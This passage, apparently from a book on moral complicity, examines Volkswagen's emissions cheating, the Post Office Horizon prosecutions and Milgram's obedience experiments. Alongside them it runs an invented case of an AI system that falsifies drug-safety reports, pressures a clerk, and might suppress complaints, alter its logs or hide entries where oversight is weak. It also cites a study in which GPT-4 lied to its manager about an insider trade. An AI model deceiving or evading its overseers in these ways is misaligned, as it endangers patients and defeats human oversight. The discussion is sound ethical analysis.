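The device came up again in 2012, when parts began to fail in cars already on the road. Engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode for too long. In separate meetings, they used a document showing how the software worked to explain this to the new head of engine development and a supervisor in quality management and product safety. Both men told them to destroy the document.

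The engineers then improved the device. They made the cars start in road mode and added a check for whether the steering wheel was being turned, since nobody turns it when a car is on rollers. Some employees again raised concerns and asked their superiors for a decision, and in April 2013 the same head of engine development approved the change. Volkswagen installed it in older cars during maintenance and told their owners that the update was an improvement.

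The objections forced managers to decide openly, which later helped prosecutors show what those managers knew. They also made it harder for any engineer who stayed on the project to plead ignorance. Before the meeting in November 2006, a junior engineer might have hoped that the software was a temporary fix or that somebody senior had found a legal basis for it, but the instruction not to get caught ruled that out.

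In Lepora and Goodin's terms, an engineer who objects to the device but builds it anyway probably shares less of the company's purpose than an enthusiastic colleague does. But the engineer contributes just as much, and the objection shows that the engineer knew the device was wrong.

### What Liang and Schmidt did

James Liang had worked in Volkswagen's diesel department since 1983. According to his plea agreement, republished by the human-rights group Equipo Nizkor as *Text of the plea agreement entered into by Volkswagen engineer* (2016), he helped plan the device and make it work. In March 2007, he sat in meetings with the EPA and the California Air Resources Board while his colleagues described the emissions system in detail but left out the device. He moved to the United States in 2008 to help launch the cars. When independent researchers found in 2014 that some of the cars polluted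 far more on the road than in tests, he joined discussions about how to answer the regulators without revealing the cause.

Liang pleaded guilty in September 2016 and cooperated with prosecutors (Fox Business, *Volkswagen Engineer Sentenced for Role in Emissions Fraud*). In August 2017, Judge Sean Cox sentenced him to 40 months in prison and fined him $200,000, a heavier punishment than prosecutors had requested (Los Angeles Times, *Volkswagen engineer gets prison term and $200,000 fine in emissions-cheating case*, 2017).

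Oliver Schmidt had no part in designing the device. He ran the company's environmental office in Michigan until February 2015 and then returned to Germany. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen Senior Manager Sentenced to 84 Months in Prison*, he learned of the device in the summer of 2015. That August, on management's instructions, he met regulators twice to seek approval for more diesel cars and hid the real reason for their emissions. In December 2017, Cox sentenced him to seven years in prison and a $400,000 fine, the most his plea deal allowed. Cox called him a "key conspirator" who had seen a chance to shine and "climb the corporate ladder" (Davies, 2017, *A Volkswagen Executive Got a 7-Year Sentence*).

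So a man who joined the scheme in its last months received twice the sentence of one who had helped to build it. Part of the explanation is legal. Liang had cooperated, and he pleaded guilty to a single count with a maximum of five years, while Schmidt admitted two counts. Schmidt was also more senior and had lied to the regulators in person. Still, coming late to a fraud and having nothing to do with its design did not help him much, and neither did his instructions from management. (The Nuremberg judges had likewise refused to treat an order as an excuse in itself.)

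Schmidt's lawyer argued that many others were more to blame, and he was probably right. By December 2017, American prosecutors had charged eight current and former Volkswagen executives, and five of them were still at large. Liang lived in the United States and the authorities arrested Schmidt in Florida, so they were punished partly because of where they happened to be.

On 26 May 2025, after a trial of almost four years, the regional court in Braunschweig, Germany, convicted four former Volkswagen managers of fraud. It sentenced the former head of diesel development to four and a half years in prison and the former head of drive electronics to two years and seven months. The other two received suspended sentences. One of them, the former head of development for the Volkswagen brand, was the most senior of the four. All four could appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. Martin Winterkorn,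 who was chief executive until the scandal broke, went on trial separately in September 2024, but an injury in an accident soon halted the trial. He has denied the charges.

### When a superior sets only the target

A superior can set a target, leave staff to find a way to meet it, and say that nobody told them to cheat if they break the law. Volkswagen only partly fits this pattern. Its managers wanted a diesel car for the American market, and the unlawful method came from engineers who knew Audi's software. But the managers in charge of engine development learned what it was and approved it more than once.

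In a simplified version of the case, the head of the department tells the engineers to pass the test by March with the same tank and budget, and adds that he doesn't want to hear about problems. The engineers install a defeat device and report that the car has passed. The head has ordered nothing unlawful, but he is wilfully blind if he believes the engineers are probably cheating and avoids asking for that reason. If it never occurs to him that they might be cheating, he may only be careless.

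A demanding target is not wrong in itself, since engineers often do things that looked impossible at first. It matters more how a superior responds when told that there is no lawful way to meet the target. An honest superior moves the deadline, finds more money or accepts a smaller boot. At Volkswagen, the head of engine development kept the target and told people not to get caught.

Engineers who are given only a target have less excuse for cheating than those who are ordered to cheat. An engineer told to install a particular piece of code can at least say that somebody else chose it. But an engineer told to pass the test by March could respond in several ways, including by saying that it cannot be done, so the decision to cheat is the engineer's own. Pressure to meet the target may make that decision easier to understand, but unlike an order, it gives the engineer no reason to think that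 cheating is permitted.

### An AI system that hands out targets

At the invented drug distributor, the AI system altered the safety reports itself and left the clerk to file them. Suppose instead that this month's draft report lists 60 serious incidents, and the system sets the clerk a target of 40 by Friday.

The clerk may be able to do part of this honestly. Five entries are duplicates, because two pharmacists wrote about the same patient, and removing them makes the report more accurate. That leaves 55, so the clerk relabels 15 collapses as dizziness to reach 40.

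The patients are in the same danger as before, but the clerk's legal position is worse. The clerk is now the principal rather than a possible accomplice to a machine, because the clerk personally made a statement knowing it was false. The clerk also can't claim to have relied on the system's judgement about those 15 patients, because the system never produced one.

The system's role is less clear. It may have picked 40 because the regulator tends to investigate above that number, without working out how the clerk would reach it. In that case it resembles a careless manager. If it predicted the relabelling and counted on it, it is closer to the manager who told his engineers not to get caught. The technician can look for evidence of this in the system's logs, whereas an employee usually can't check a human manager's private thoughts.

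The owners gave the system a sales target, and the system now gives the clerk a reporting target. Neither the owners nor the system has asked for a false report. But the healthcare-billing simulation suggests the owners should expect that a target alone may lead to cheating, either by the system or by someone it pressures.

The clerk can test the target by telling the system that only five entries are duplicates and that 55 is the honest figure. If the system accepts 55, the problem is solved. If it repeats that the figure must be 40, the clerk has learned less than Volkswagen's engineers did from their manager, because the system may not have treated the message as an objection. But the clerk knows that the target cannot be met honestly, and should take the problem to the director.

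### Whether Volkswagen itself did wrong

Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies in March 2017 and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion penalty, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty in Connection with Conspiracy*. Under American law, a company is liable for crimes that employees commit within the scope of their jobs and at least partly for its benefit. That rule establishes legal liability but leaves open the philosophical question of whether the company itself did anything wrong.

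In *The Contours of Corporate Moral Agency* (*Law and Philosophy*, 2023), Strudler argues that Volkswagen itself did not cheat. He accepts for the sake of argument that groups can be agents and asks which people make up the group that cheated. If the group is Volkswagen's managers, blaming "Volkswagen" adds nothing to blaming them. If it is everyone who works there, it includes people who install windscreens and serve lunch, and who knew nothing about the device.

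Strudler compares the company to a ship seized by three pirates, who enslave the crew and agree to turn south. One of the pirates turns the wheel while the crew scrub the deck. It would be odd to say that everyone on board turned the ship. Volkswagen's ordinary workers had more freedom than the crew, but they had no more say in the emissions scheme than the crew had in the ship's course.

Philip Pettit answers that employees commit themselves to backing what the company's spokespeople say. Strudler doubts that they do. An electrician accepts a foreman's instructions about wiring in return for wages, and that gives her no reason to back the company's choice of tyre supplier, let alone a fraud. Strudler extends the point to people who know what their company is doing. Someone may hate what a weapons firm makes, protest against it in public and keep working there because they need the money.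 That person may be wrong to stay, but staying does not authorise what the firm does. Strudler concludes that the agents in the Volkswagen case were the managers and the engineers they enlisted. He thinks companies should not be prosecuted, but that compensation should still come from their funds.

He is right about the windscreen fitters, but the company could still have acted, because a group can act without all of its members taking part. A university awards degrees, for example, even though its gardeners have no say in them.

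The device's history also raises a difficulty for Strudler's view that blaming the company adds nothing to blaming its managers. At least three successive heads of engine development approved or concealed the device between 2006 and 2015. It seems more likely that each new head inherited a product line that depended on it, and staff who were used to working with it, than that the company just appointed one dishonest manager after another. That gives some support to the idea that something lasting about the company helped produce the wrong. Strudler could reply that each head was still free to stop it, which is true and a good reason to blame them too.

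### Culture as a ground for complicity

The lasting thing might be a culture, meaning the habits and attitudes that people at a company pass on to one another. Strudler and William Laufer once argued in an article that a company's policies, goals and practices can amount to action by the company. Strudler now rejects this view, though he admits he has not persuaded Laufer. Australia's federal Criminal Code lets prosecutors prove a company's fault by showing that its culture encouraged or tolerated the offence.

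In *Sharing Responsibility* (1992), the philosopher Larry May took the bolder view that people who share the attitudes that lead to a harm share responsibility for it, even if only some of them act on those attitudes. Individual staff would then be answerable for their company's culture. An engineer who never touched the defeat device could be partly responsible if he treated cheating the test as a clever trick and laughed at colleagues who worried about it.

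The destruction of documents in 2015 shows how such habits might spread. As Volkswagen prepared to confess, an in-house lawyer told engineers that an order to preserve documents was coming and that they should check what they had. Several took this as a hint to delete files. Word of the advice reached people who had not been at the lawyer's meetings, and about 40 employees of Volkswagen and Audi deleted thousands of documents. The employees were also trying to protect themselves from prosecution, so culture is only part of the explanation.

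May's view is plausible for people who help to sustain a culture, but much less so for those who merely work near it. The engineer who mocks a worried colleague makes it harder for the next person to object, which is a small contribution in Lepora and Goodin's sense. The windscreen fitter makes no such contribution. Someone who privately approves of the cheating without ever saying so may have a bad attitude but has not helped anyone to cheat.

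Staff can form a culture like this around an AI system too. Suppose the distributor hires a second clerk, and the first one explains that nobody compares the reports with the pharmacists' letters because it only slows things down. Even if the first clerk never files another false report, they would share the blame for the ones the new clerk files. The system benefits from the habit without having to encourage it.

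### Refusing, resigning or reporting

An employee who doubts that a task is lawful can refuse to do it, resign or report it.

Refusing ends the employee's contribution, but how much it achieves beyond that depends on how easily someone else can take over. Volkswagen needed skilled engineers to calibrate the defeat device, so several refusals at once might have delayed the launch. An assistant is easier to replace. In September 2015, a senior manager obtained a hard drive containing emails and asked his assistant to throw it away. If the assistant had refused, the manager could have done it himself, but he would have had to explain why he wanted the drive gone.

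When a worker refuses a task, an AI system may give it to another worker without asking why and without any human noticing. The distributor's clerk should therefore report the refusal to a person as well as to the system.

Resigning also ends the employee's contribution and protects them from being drawn in further. But it removes someone who knows about the wrongdoing, which may become easier to continue if that person leaves quietly. If an engineer had resigned from Volkswagen in 2006 without telling anyone outside the company about the cheating, they would have done no further wrong, but the cars would probably still have gone on sale.

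Reporting can stop the wrongdoing itself. At Volkswagen, objections raised up the chain of command failed in 2006 and again in 2013 because the people who received them wanted the device. The supervisor of quality management, a department that might have seemed more independent, was one of the two men who ordered engineers to destroy the document in 2012.

The report that led Volkswagen to admit the cheating was made to someone outside the company. On 18 August 2015, managers approved a script for continuing to hide the device at a meeting with the California regulators. At the meeting the next day, an employee disobeyed his instructions and explained that some of the cars treated their emissions differently on test rollers than on the road. Volkswagen admitted to the device within about two weeks, and the EPA made the violation public on 18 September. If someone had told the EPA in November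 2006, the agency might have stopped the project before the first car reached a customer.

An employee in 2006 had little reason to expect the law to protect them if they reported the cheating. The US Clean Air Act forbids employers to punish workers who report violations, but a worker has only 30 days to complain about retaliation. The Act would probably not have protected an engineer employed in Germany, because American courts generally presume that such laws do not apply abroad.

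Germany had no general whistleblower law at the time. In *Heinisch v. Germany* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of a Berlin nurse whose employer dismissed her after she filed a criminal complaint about poor care in a nursing home. But she had lost in the German appeal court, and the ruling came six years after her dismissal. An engineer with a mortgage could reasonably have been afraid to take the same risk.

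A German law in force since July 2023, based on a 2019 European Union directive, is much stronger. Employees can choose to report to an office inside the company or directly to a public authority. If the employer then treats them worse and they claim retaliation, the employer has to prove that it had another reason. If the distributor operated under this law and its system halved the clerk's hours a week after a report, the owners would have to explain the cut, and could not simply answer that the software draws up the rota. However, the law does not excuse crimes that the employee has already helped to commit, so it is safer to report before making any false statements.

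### Who receives the report

An employee can refuse or resign no matter who is in charge, but a report needs someone to receive it and act on it. Volkswagen's plea agreement addressed a similar problem by requiring the company to accept an outside monitor for up to three years. The monitor would normally report suspected misconduct to the company's own lawyers or compliance staff, but was to go straight to prosecutors in some cases, such as when senior managers were involved or public health was at risk.

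The same precaution matters even more at the distributor. Suppose staff report concerns through an online form, and the AI system sorts the forms and sends the director a weekly summary. A system that deletes reports of patients' collapses to protect a sales target has the same reason to delete a complaint about it. It could also pass the complaint on as a "formatting question", and the clerk would believe that a person had considered it and seen no problem.

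The clerk therefore needs to speak to the director in person, bring the letters on paper and ask the director to answer personally rather than through the system. If the director has no power or won't listen, the clerk can phone the regulator. Writing through the company's reporting account would be a mistake, because the system prepares the messages sent from that account.

The director has to keep that route open. A director who accepts the system's weekly summary as the only source of complaints leaves staff with nobody to tell, and should at least publish a telephone number that the system does not answer.

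## The Post Office: staff who acted on a computer's word

Volkswagen's engineers had written their software and knew what it did. By contrast, most of the people who helped the British Post Office prosecute its own branch operators had never examined the workings of Horizon, the accounting system whose figures were used as evidence. They trusted the figures, and some continued to do so after they had good reason to doubt them.

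In July 2025 the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, published the first volume of its report, which covers the victims and their compensation. *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes* (Payne, 2025) gives the report's main figures. About 1,000 people across the UK were wrongfully prosecuted and convicted between 1999 and 2015. Williams found a "real possibility" that 13 people took their own lives as a result of the scandal, and 59 people had contemplated suicide, 10 of whom attempted it. About 236 people went to prison, according to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system*. Lower totals of around 700 convictions generally leave out cases brought by prosecutors other than the Post Office.

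### How a shortfall became a prosecution

Subpostmasters are self-employed people who run post office branches under contract, often from a village shop. The Post Office began installing Horizon in their branches in 1999. At the end of each accounting period, the subpostmaster counted the cash and stock, and Horizon showed how much there should be. If the count fell short, the Post Office usually told the subpostmaster to pay the difference. Those who could not pay still had to sign off the accounts to open the next morning, and anyone who signed for cash that was not there risked a charge of false accounting.

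Jo Hamilton ran a branch in a Hampshire village. When she reported a shortfall of about £2,000 to the helpline and followed its advice, the shortfall doubled, and it eventually reached £36,000. The Post Office charged her with theft, although its investigator had reported finding no evidence of it. It dropped the theft charge when she admitted false accounting and agreed to repay the money.

In cases like hers, the Post Office was the alleged victim, the investigator and the prosecutor, so it could go to court without an outsider first asking whether any money was missing.

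Horizon had many faults. One, named after the Callendar Square branch in Falkirk, could stop entries made on one terminal from appearing on the branch's other terminals, so staff entered the same transfer twice. Engineers at Fujitsu, the company that ran the system, could also change a branch's accounts from their own offices without the operator knowing. The Post Office denied for years that this was possible.

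The courts learned the extent of this only when more than 500 subpostmasters sued. In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), Mr Justice Fraser found that the first version of Horizon, in use until 2010, was not remotely robust. In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Hamilton's. It held that the Post Office had known of serious problems with Horizon and failed to investigate them properly or disclose them to defendants. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024.

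### Investigators and lawyers

Post Office investigators questioned the operators and gathered the evidence. One investigator, Stephen Bradshaw, told the inquiry in January 2024 that he was not technically minded and that nobody had told him about faults in Horizon. In 2012 he had signed a witness statement expressing the Post Office's "absolute confidence" in the system. He said lawyers had supplied those words.

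Investigators could not have found a programming error, but they could have asked Fujitsu for the detailed record of a branch's transactions. The Post Office often prosecuted without that record. Investigators could also have compared cases. Many operators have said that the Post Office told them nobody else was having trouble with Horizon, and the investigators, who handled many complaints, were well placed to know that this was false. Payne reports that Williams singled out the investigators' behaviour, writing that operators would have found the experience "troubling at best and harrowing at worst".

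The lawyers had a clearer duty, because a prosecutor in England must disclose material that might reasonably undermine the prosecution's case or help the defence. In October 2010 the Post Office tried Seema Misra, a Surrey subpostmistress, for stealing about £74,000. Around that time, Post Office and Fujitsu staff met to discuss a bug that had made the accounts of about 60 branches disagree with the central records. A note of the meeting listed the risk to court cases in which operators were disputing Horizon's figures. Nobody told Misra's lawyers about the bug. The jury convicted her, and she went to prison while pregnant.

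Jarnail Singh, a Post Office lawyer who worked on the case, emailed colleagues afterwards that he hoped it would discourage other defendants from joining the "Horizon bashing bandwagon". At the inquiry, counsel showed him evidence that a Fujitsu report on the bug had reached him a few days before the trial. He denied that he had known about the bug or covered it up.

Another lawyer, the barrister Simon Clarke, worked at a firm that prosecuted for the Post Office. In 2013 he warned that the Fujitsu engineer who had vouched for Horizon had failed to mention bugs he knew about, and advised the Post Office not to use him as an expert again. The Post Office stopped relying on the engineer and had the firm review past cases, but the convicted operators did not see Clarke's advice until 2020, when many had already served their sentences.

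The first disciplinary case to reach a tribunal may do little to establish what the lawyers knew. Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* reports that the solicitors' regulator has brought proceedings against Jane MacLeod, the Post Office's top lawyer from 2015 to 2019. The regulator alleges that she failed to cooperate fully when the inquiry asked her to give oral evidence.

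### Engineers and executives

Gareth Jenkins, the engineer Clarke criticised, had given evidence at Misra's trial and supplied statements in other cases. He knew more about Horizon than anyone else in the courtroom. He told the inquiry in 2024 that nobody had properly explained an expert witness's duties to him, and that he had believed the system was generally working well. The 2010 bug also arose in a newer version of Horizon than the one Misra had used, so he had some reason to think it did not explain her losses.

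But the jury had to decide how far to trust Horizon's figures and the people who vouched for them. Even someone who didn't know the rules for expert witnesses could see that the jury would want to hear about a recent fault that had caused errors in dozens of accounts. If Jenkins was unsure whether the fault mattered, he could have mentioned it and let the lawyers argue about it.

Richard Roll, who worked on Horizon at Fujitsu in the early 2000s, told the BBC in 2015 that engineers could change branch accounts remotely, and later gave evidence for the subpostmasters. Fujitsu's European head, Paul Patterson, has since apologised for the company's part in the prosecutions and accepted that staff knew of bugs from the beginning.

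Paula Vennells was chief executive of the Post Office from 2012 to 2019. She admitted mistakes but told the inquiry that she had been "too trusting" and had "no sense there was any conspiracy at all", according to The Independent's *First Post Office inquiry report stops short of attributing blame*. Unlike an investigator, she could have ordered an outside examination of the whole system and published the findings. The Post Office did hire independent accountants, Second Sight, in 2012. They reported problems in 2013, and the Post Office ended their work in 2015.

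In January 2015, before she answered questions from MPs, Vennells emailed colleagues to ask whether anyone could enter the branch accounts remotely. She asked for the true answer, but added that she hoped it was no and that she needed to be able to say so. A subordinate reading this knows which answer will be welcome. An executive who wants the truth from people with something to lose does better to ask for the evidence on both sides.

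Williams has not yet said who was to blame. In his first volume, he wrote that some senior and less senior employees "knew or, at the very least should have known" that the early system could make errors, and that the Post Office still "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

Sir Wyn Williams will publish his remaining five volumes together. He said in July that he was still some months from finishing, partly because he must first let the people he criticises respond (Williams, 2026, *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*). UA.News' *UK police focus on 15 suspects in Horizon case*, which relays a BBC report, gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

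The police investigation is also unfinished. Rowe reports in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe* that by the end of November 2026, officers were concentrating on 15 suspects and had interviewed 12 of them under caution. They were still preparing files for prosecutors, who will decide whether to charge anyone. Earlier in the year, the officer in charge had said the files could be ready by late 2027 or early 2028 if he had enough investigators.

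### Wilful blindness, negligence and honest reliance

Wilful blindness lies between knowing about a fault and merely being in a position to know. The US Supreme Court set out the usual American test in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011). A Hong Kong company had bought a deep fryer made by the French firm SEB and copied everything except its outward appearance. It then asked a lawyer to check whether its own fryer infringed any American patents, without telling him it was a copy. He found no problem, but SEB did have a patent, and the company argued that it had not known.

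The Court held that the company's ignorance did not protect it. A person is wilfully blind if

- he believes there is a high probability that a fact exists, and
- he takes deliberate steps to avoid learning of it.

The Court reasoned that someone who meets both conditions can almost be said to have known. That matters wherever liability depends on knowledge, as it did for the men who sold Zyklon B. The Court treated wilful blindness as a greater fault than recklessness, where a person knows of a substantial and unjustified risk and carries on, or negligence, where a person should have known of such a risk but did not. English courts, which would try any Post Office staff, have a similar concept of someone who shuts his eyes to the obvious.

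An internal Post Office report from August 2010 shows how hard the test can be to apply. Rod Ismay, a senior manager, defended Horizon in the report and later told the inquiry that his managing director had asked him to set out only the reasons for confidence in it. He advised against an independent review, warning that the Post Office would have to disclose it in court and that prosecutions would have to stop if the Post Office appeared to doubt its own system.

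Anyone who turned down a review for that reason took a deliberate step to avoid learning something, which meets the second condition. Whether they met the first depends on what they believed. A manager was wilfully blind if they thought Horizon probably had serious hidden faults and refused a review so as not to find them, but not if they sincerely thought it was sound and feared that a needless review would free guilty people.

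The test therefore lets off people who are good at persuading themselves that nothing is wrong. A manager who dismisses each complaint may never come to believe that a fault is likely, and so would not count as wilfully blind. The manager may still be negligent, and the harm to the operators is the same. I think this is a reason to judge powerful people partly by what they should have found out, at least outside the criminal courts. The American courts judged John Park that way over his warehouses.

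Some people rely on a system they cannot inspect and do nothing wrong. Suppose a trainee in the Post Office's accounts department sends out demands for payment in 2001. She has no access to Horizon's code, she has heard of no complaints, and her supervisor has told her that the engineers test the system thoroughly, so she has no reason to doubt it. If, ten years later, she had a drawer full of letters from operators who all described the same problem, she would have to take her doubts to someone who could check, not just to the supervisor who had reassured her.

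Someone who honestly relies on a system also needs it to be reliable enough for the conclusion they draw. Horizon could have been very reliable overall and still have led to many false accusations. Suppose 12,000 branches balance their accounts 12 times a year, and the system wrongly reports a large shortfall in only one of every 10,000 balances. That makes about 14 false shortfalls a year. If 20 operators a year really steal, and nothing else causes large shortfalls, about two in five of the operators under suspicion are innocent. So even a person who reasonably believed that Horizon nearly always worked would not have been justified in treating one of its reported shortfalls as proof of theft.

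Police officers may soon depend on an opaque system too. The Home Office's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms* describes plans for AI tools to help them sort and summarise evidence, because an average fraud case now contains over four million documents. Nobody can read them all, so some reliance is unavoidable. Rebecca Smart, a criminal lawyer quoted in Solicitors Journal's *AI to transform police disclosure process*, warns of a culture in which people treat flawed automated outputs as "neutral and unchallengeable". An officer can guard against this by reading a random sample of the documents the tool set aside, and reading more if the sample contains something the defence should have seen.

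### The presumption that computers work

The law made it easier to rely on Horizon without checking it. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who used a computer's records as evidence to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed the section on the Law Commission's recommendation, and courts in England and Wales have since presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence otherwise. Once a defendant produces such evidence, the prosecution has to prove that the computer was reliable, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains.

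This sounds fair if both sides can examine the machine, but a subpostmaster could see only a screen. Subpostmasters needed evidence of a fault to challenge the presumption, and the records that might have revealed one belonged to the Post Office and Fujitsu, which insisted there was no fault. Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law* adds that the Post Office had itself argued for the change in the law. The article also blames the Law Commission for assuming that most computer errors are visible to the user.

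The ministry asked for views on reform in early 2025. It proposed to cover evidence that software generates, including AI output, and to exclude material a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs. In 2026 members of the House of Lords proposed an amendment to replace the presumption. It would let a court admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). In the debate on 10 March, Lord Beamish complained that the approach under discussion left the presumption in place. A government minister, Lord Stockwood, has spoken of work to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion", according to GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence*.

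The United States has not settled the question either. A proposed federal rule would hold machine-generated evidence to the standards for expert testimony when no expert presents it. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the responsible committee sent the proposal back for more work in June 2026. One objection was that poorer litigants could not afford the experts they would need.

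A better rule would have forced the Post Office to answer questions about Horizon in court, but not to answer them honestly. The ministry cautioned that new rules of evidence would not deal with deliberate failures to disclose, according to Legal Cheek's *Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal* (2025). The presumption is also a rule for courts, so it never gave an investigator with many complaints a reason to believe that they were all false.

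### A system with reasons to mislead

Horizon was faulty, but it had no goals and gained nothing from a conviction, and its bugs gave some branches a surplus. People at the Post Office chose to tell courts that the system was sound, so the inquiry and the police are looking for wrongdoers among the staff of two companies. The subpostmasters were blamed for the faults of a system they could not control, like human operators who take the blame when an automated system fails.

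The invented drug distributor's AI system is different, because it hides the patients' collapses to meet its sales target, so its errors all favour higher sales. An employee who finds five mistakes in a month that all make a drug look safer has much more reason for suspicion than one who finds five random mistakes.

It also matters who controls the evidence. An engineer with access to Horizon's records could trace a bug, because Horizon did not alter those records when somebody started investigating. An AI system trying to avoid discovery might alter its own. It might also learn which reports the director only skims, such as those on drugs other than the best-seller, and hide the collapses there. A check on such a system has to be hard to predict and has to use information the system does not handle. For example, the director could phone three pharmacists picked at random.

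AI systems have misled the people they report to, at least in simulations. In *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (2023), Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues had GPT-4, an older language model, trade shares for an imaginary firm. Under pressure to make money, it often acted on an insider tip and then gave its manager a false reason for the trade. The researchers could see the real reason in working notes hidden from the simulated manager.

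Hiding the faults at the Post Office required many people to help, or at least stay silent, and each of them could have spoken up. The distributor may have no such people, so more of its staff may be honestly ignorant. But staff who know that a system has the motive and means to deceive them have less excuse for accepting its output without checking.

### The clerk who never asks

Suppose the clerk's screen shows that the AI system has changed 31 entries in the safety report since Tuesday. The clerk files the report and never asks why the system changed them. The clerk knows about the changes but not that they were false, since they might have removed duplicates or corrected drug names.

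If the changes look routine and the clerk has seen nothing else, the clerk is probably relying on them honestly, since nobody can investigate every correction. If several of the changes turn "collapse" into "dizziness" and the clerk files the report without reading them, the clerk is negligent if checking the changes is part of the job. A clerk who notices the pattern, thinks it might well be hiding something and files the report anyway is reckless.

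Wilful blindness requires more. The clerk might read the changes, conclude that the patients probably did collapse, and then ask the technician to stop the pharmacists' letters from appearing on the clerk's screen. The clerk would then believe the fact was likely and would have acted to avoid confirming it. A court applying *Global-Tech* could treat this much like knowledge, and not having seen the letters would be no defence.

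A clerk who has the same belief but never asks is a harder case, because the Court spoke of deliberate actions and staying silent may not count as one. I see little moral difference between this clerk and the one who had the letters blocked. If asking would take one phone call, and the clerk does not make it for fear of the answer, that clerk has also chosen not to know.

Asking the AI system is not enough, just as ringing the Horizon helpline was not enough for Hamilton. A clerk who asks it why "collapse" became "dizziness", receives a fluent paragraph about medical coding and goes back to work has made some effort, which counts for something the first time. But the clerk could read the original letters in ten minutes. The clerk asked only for show if they skip the letters because they suspect the letters would contradict the explanation.

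The system could also keep the clerk ignorant on its own. It might hide the list of changes, or send the letters to a folder the clerk cannot open and describe them as delivery complaints. The clerk is not to blame for this ignorance if there is no other sign that anything is wrong. But if a pharmacist rings to ask what happened to her letter about a patient who collapsed, the clerk has such a sign and can be blamed for remaining ignorant.

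## Experiments on obedience to human and AI superiors

In August 1961, the psychologist Stanley Milgram began testing how far ordinary people would go in hurting a stranger on someone else's orders. He recruited members of the public for what they believed was a study of memory at Yale University. The version he published in 1963 used 40 men aged 20 to 50, according to *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026). In each session, run by an experimenter, the volunteer was the "teacher" and had to give an electric shock to a "learner" in the next room each time the learner made a mistake in remembering pairs of words. Each shock was supposedly stronger than the last, up to 450 volts, but the shocks were fake, and the experimenter and the learner both worked for Milgram. If the volunteer hesitated, the experimenter used set phrases such as "The experiment requires that you continue."

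In the best-known version of Milgram's experiment, the learner cried out through the wall, and 25 of 40 volunteers still went on to 450 volts. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) notes that this was about 500 times the share psychiatrists had predicted after reading the plan. But Milgram ran 23 versions, and obedience varied greatly between them. *Meta-Milgram* pooled 21 versions, with 740 participants, and found that 43.6 per cent went to the end.

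| Version | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Learner cries out from the next room | 25 of 40 |
| Volunteer holds the learner's hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| Volunteer reads out the words while someone else gives the shocks | 37 of 40 |
| Two fellow teachers refuse to continue | 4 of 40 |
| Volunteer chooses the voltage | 1 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves and is available only by telephone | 9 of 40 |
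| Experimenter leaves recorded instructions | 15 of 40 |

The last two versions most resemble the position of a clerk who reads an AI system's instructions on a screen. Obedience fell sharply once the experimenter left the room. With 40 people in each version, the difference between the telephone and recording versions could easily be due to chance. Milgram also reported that some volunteers gave weaker shocks than instructed while assuring the experimenter by telephone that they were following his instructions. The clerk at the drug distributor could not secretly disobey like this, because the AI system would detect that a report had not gone out.

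### Two explanations, and what they predict for an AI superior

Milgram thought that people who take orders can enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as instruments of someone else's will and no longer feel fully responsible for what they do. Later experiments with real shocks give this some support. Emilie Caspar reports in *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* that people who shocked someone on her orders felt less responsibility and guilt than people who were free to choose. Of about 800 volunteers she had tested, only 27 disobeyed.

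Stephen Reicher and other psychologists argue instead that Milgram's volunteers continued because they identified with the experimenter's cause, believed in science and wanted to be good participants. Part of the evidence is how volunteers responded to the experimenter's set phrases. The first three were requests or appeals to the experiment, and they often worked. The fourth told volunteers that they had no choice, and it led to refusals, which is odd if people were simply obeying orders.

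Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, defend Milgram's account. They reply that the fourth phrase contradicted an earlier promise that volunteers could leave whenever they liked. They also cite a study in which people obeyed just as much when they thought the research was a commercial marketing test, which is hard to explain by devotion to science. But they acknowledge that when Milgram asked his volunteers to divide responsibility for the learner's suffering, those who had obeyed to the end gave the experimenter only slightly more than they gave themselves, which is awkward for his account. The volunteers answered after the experiment, though, so their answers may not match what they felt while pressing the switches.

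Grzyb and Dolinski's own experiment does little to settle whether feeling responsible makes people less obedient. They expected that people who had first taught the learner would feel more responsible for his mistakes and so obey less. In a shortened procedure that ended at 150 volts, 31 of 40 such people pressed every switch, compared with 36 of 40 who only tested him. The difference was not statistically significant, although those who had taught him needed more prompting.

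On Milgram's account, how readily people obey an AI superior depends on whether they feel able to hand responsibility to it. A clerk who thinks "the system decided" may obey as readily as Milgram's volunteers did, while one who thinks a program cannot answer for anything may still feel responsible. If Reicher is right, it matters more whether the clerk shares the purpose behind the instruction. A clerk who is proud of getting medicines to patients might go along with the distributor's system for that reason, but turn against it on learning that it hides patients' collapses.

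Embarrassment may also matter. Grzyb and Dolinski cite an analysis that compared versions of Milgram's experiment. On average, about 55 per cent of participants obeyed to the end in versions where stopping meant confronting the experimenter, compared with 11 per cent in versions where it did not. Few people worry about being rude to software, so if embarrassment does matter, we would expect less obedience to an AI system.

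### Unethical instructions from an AI supervisor

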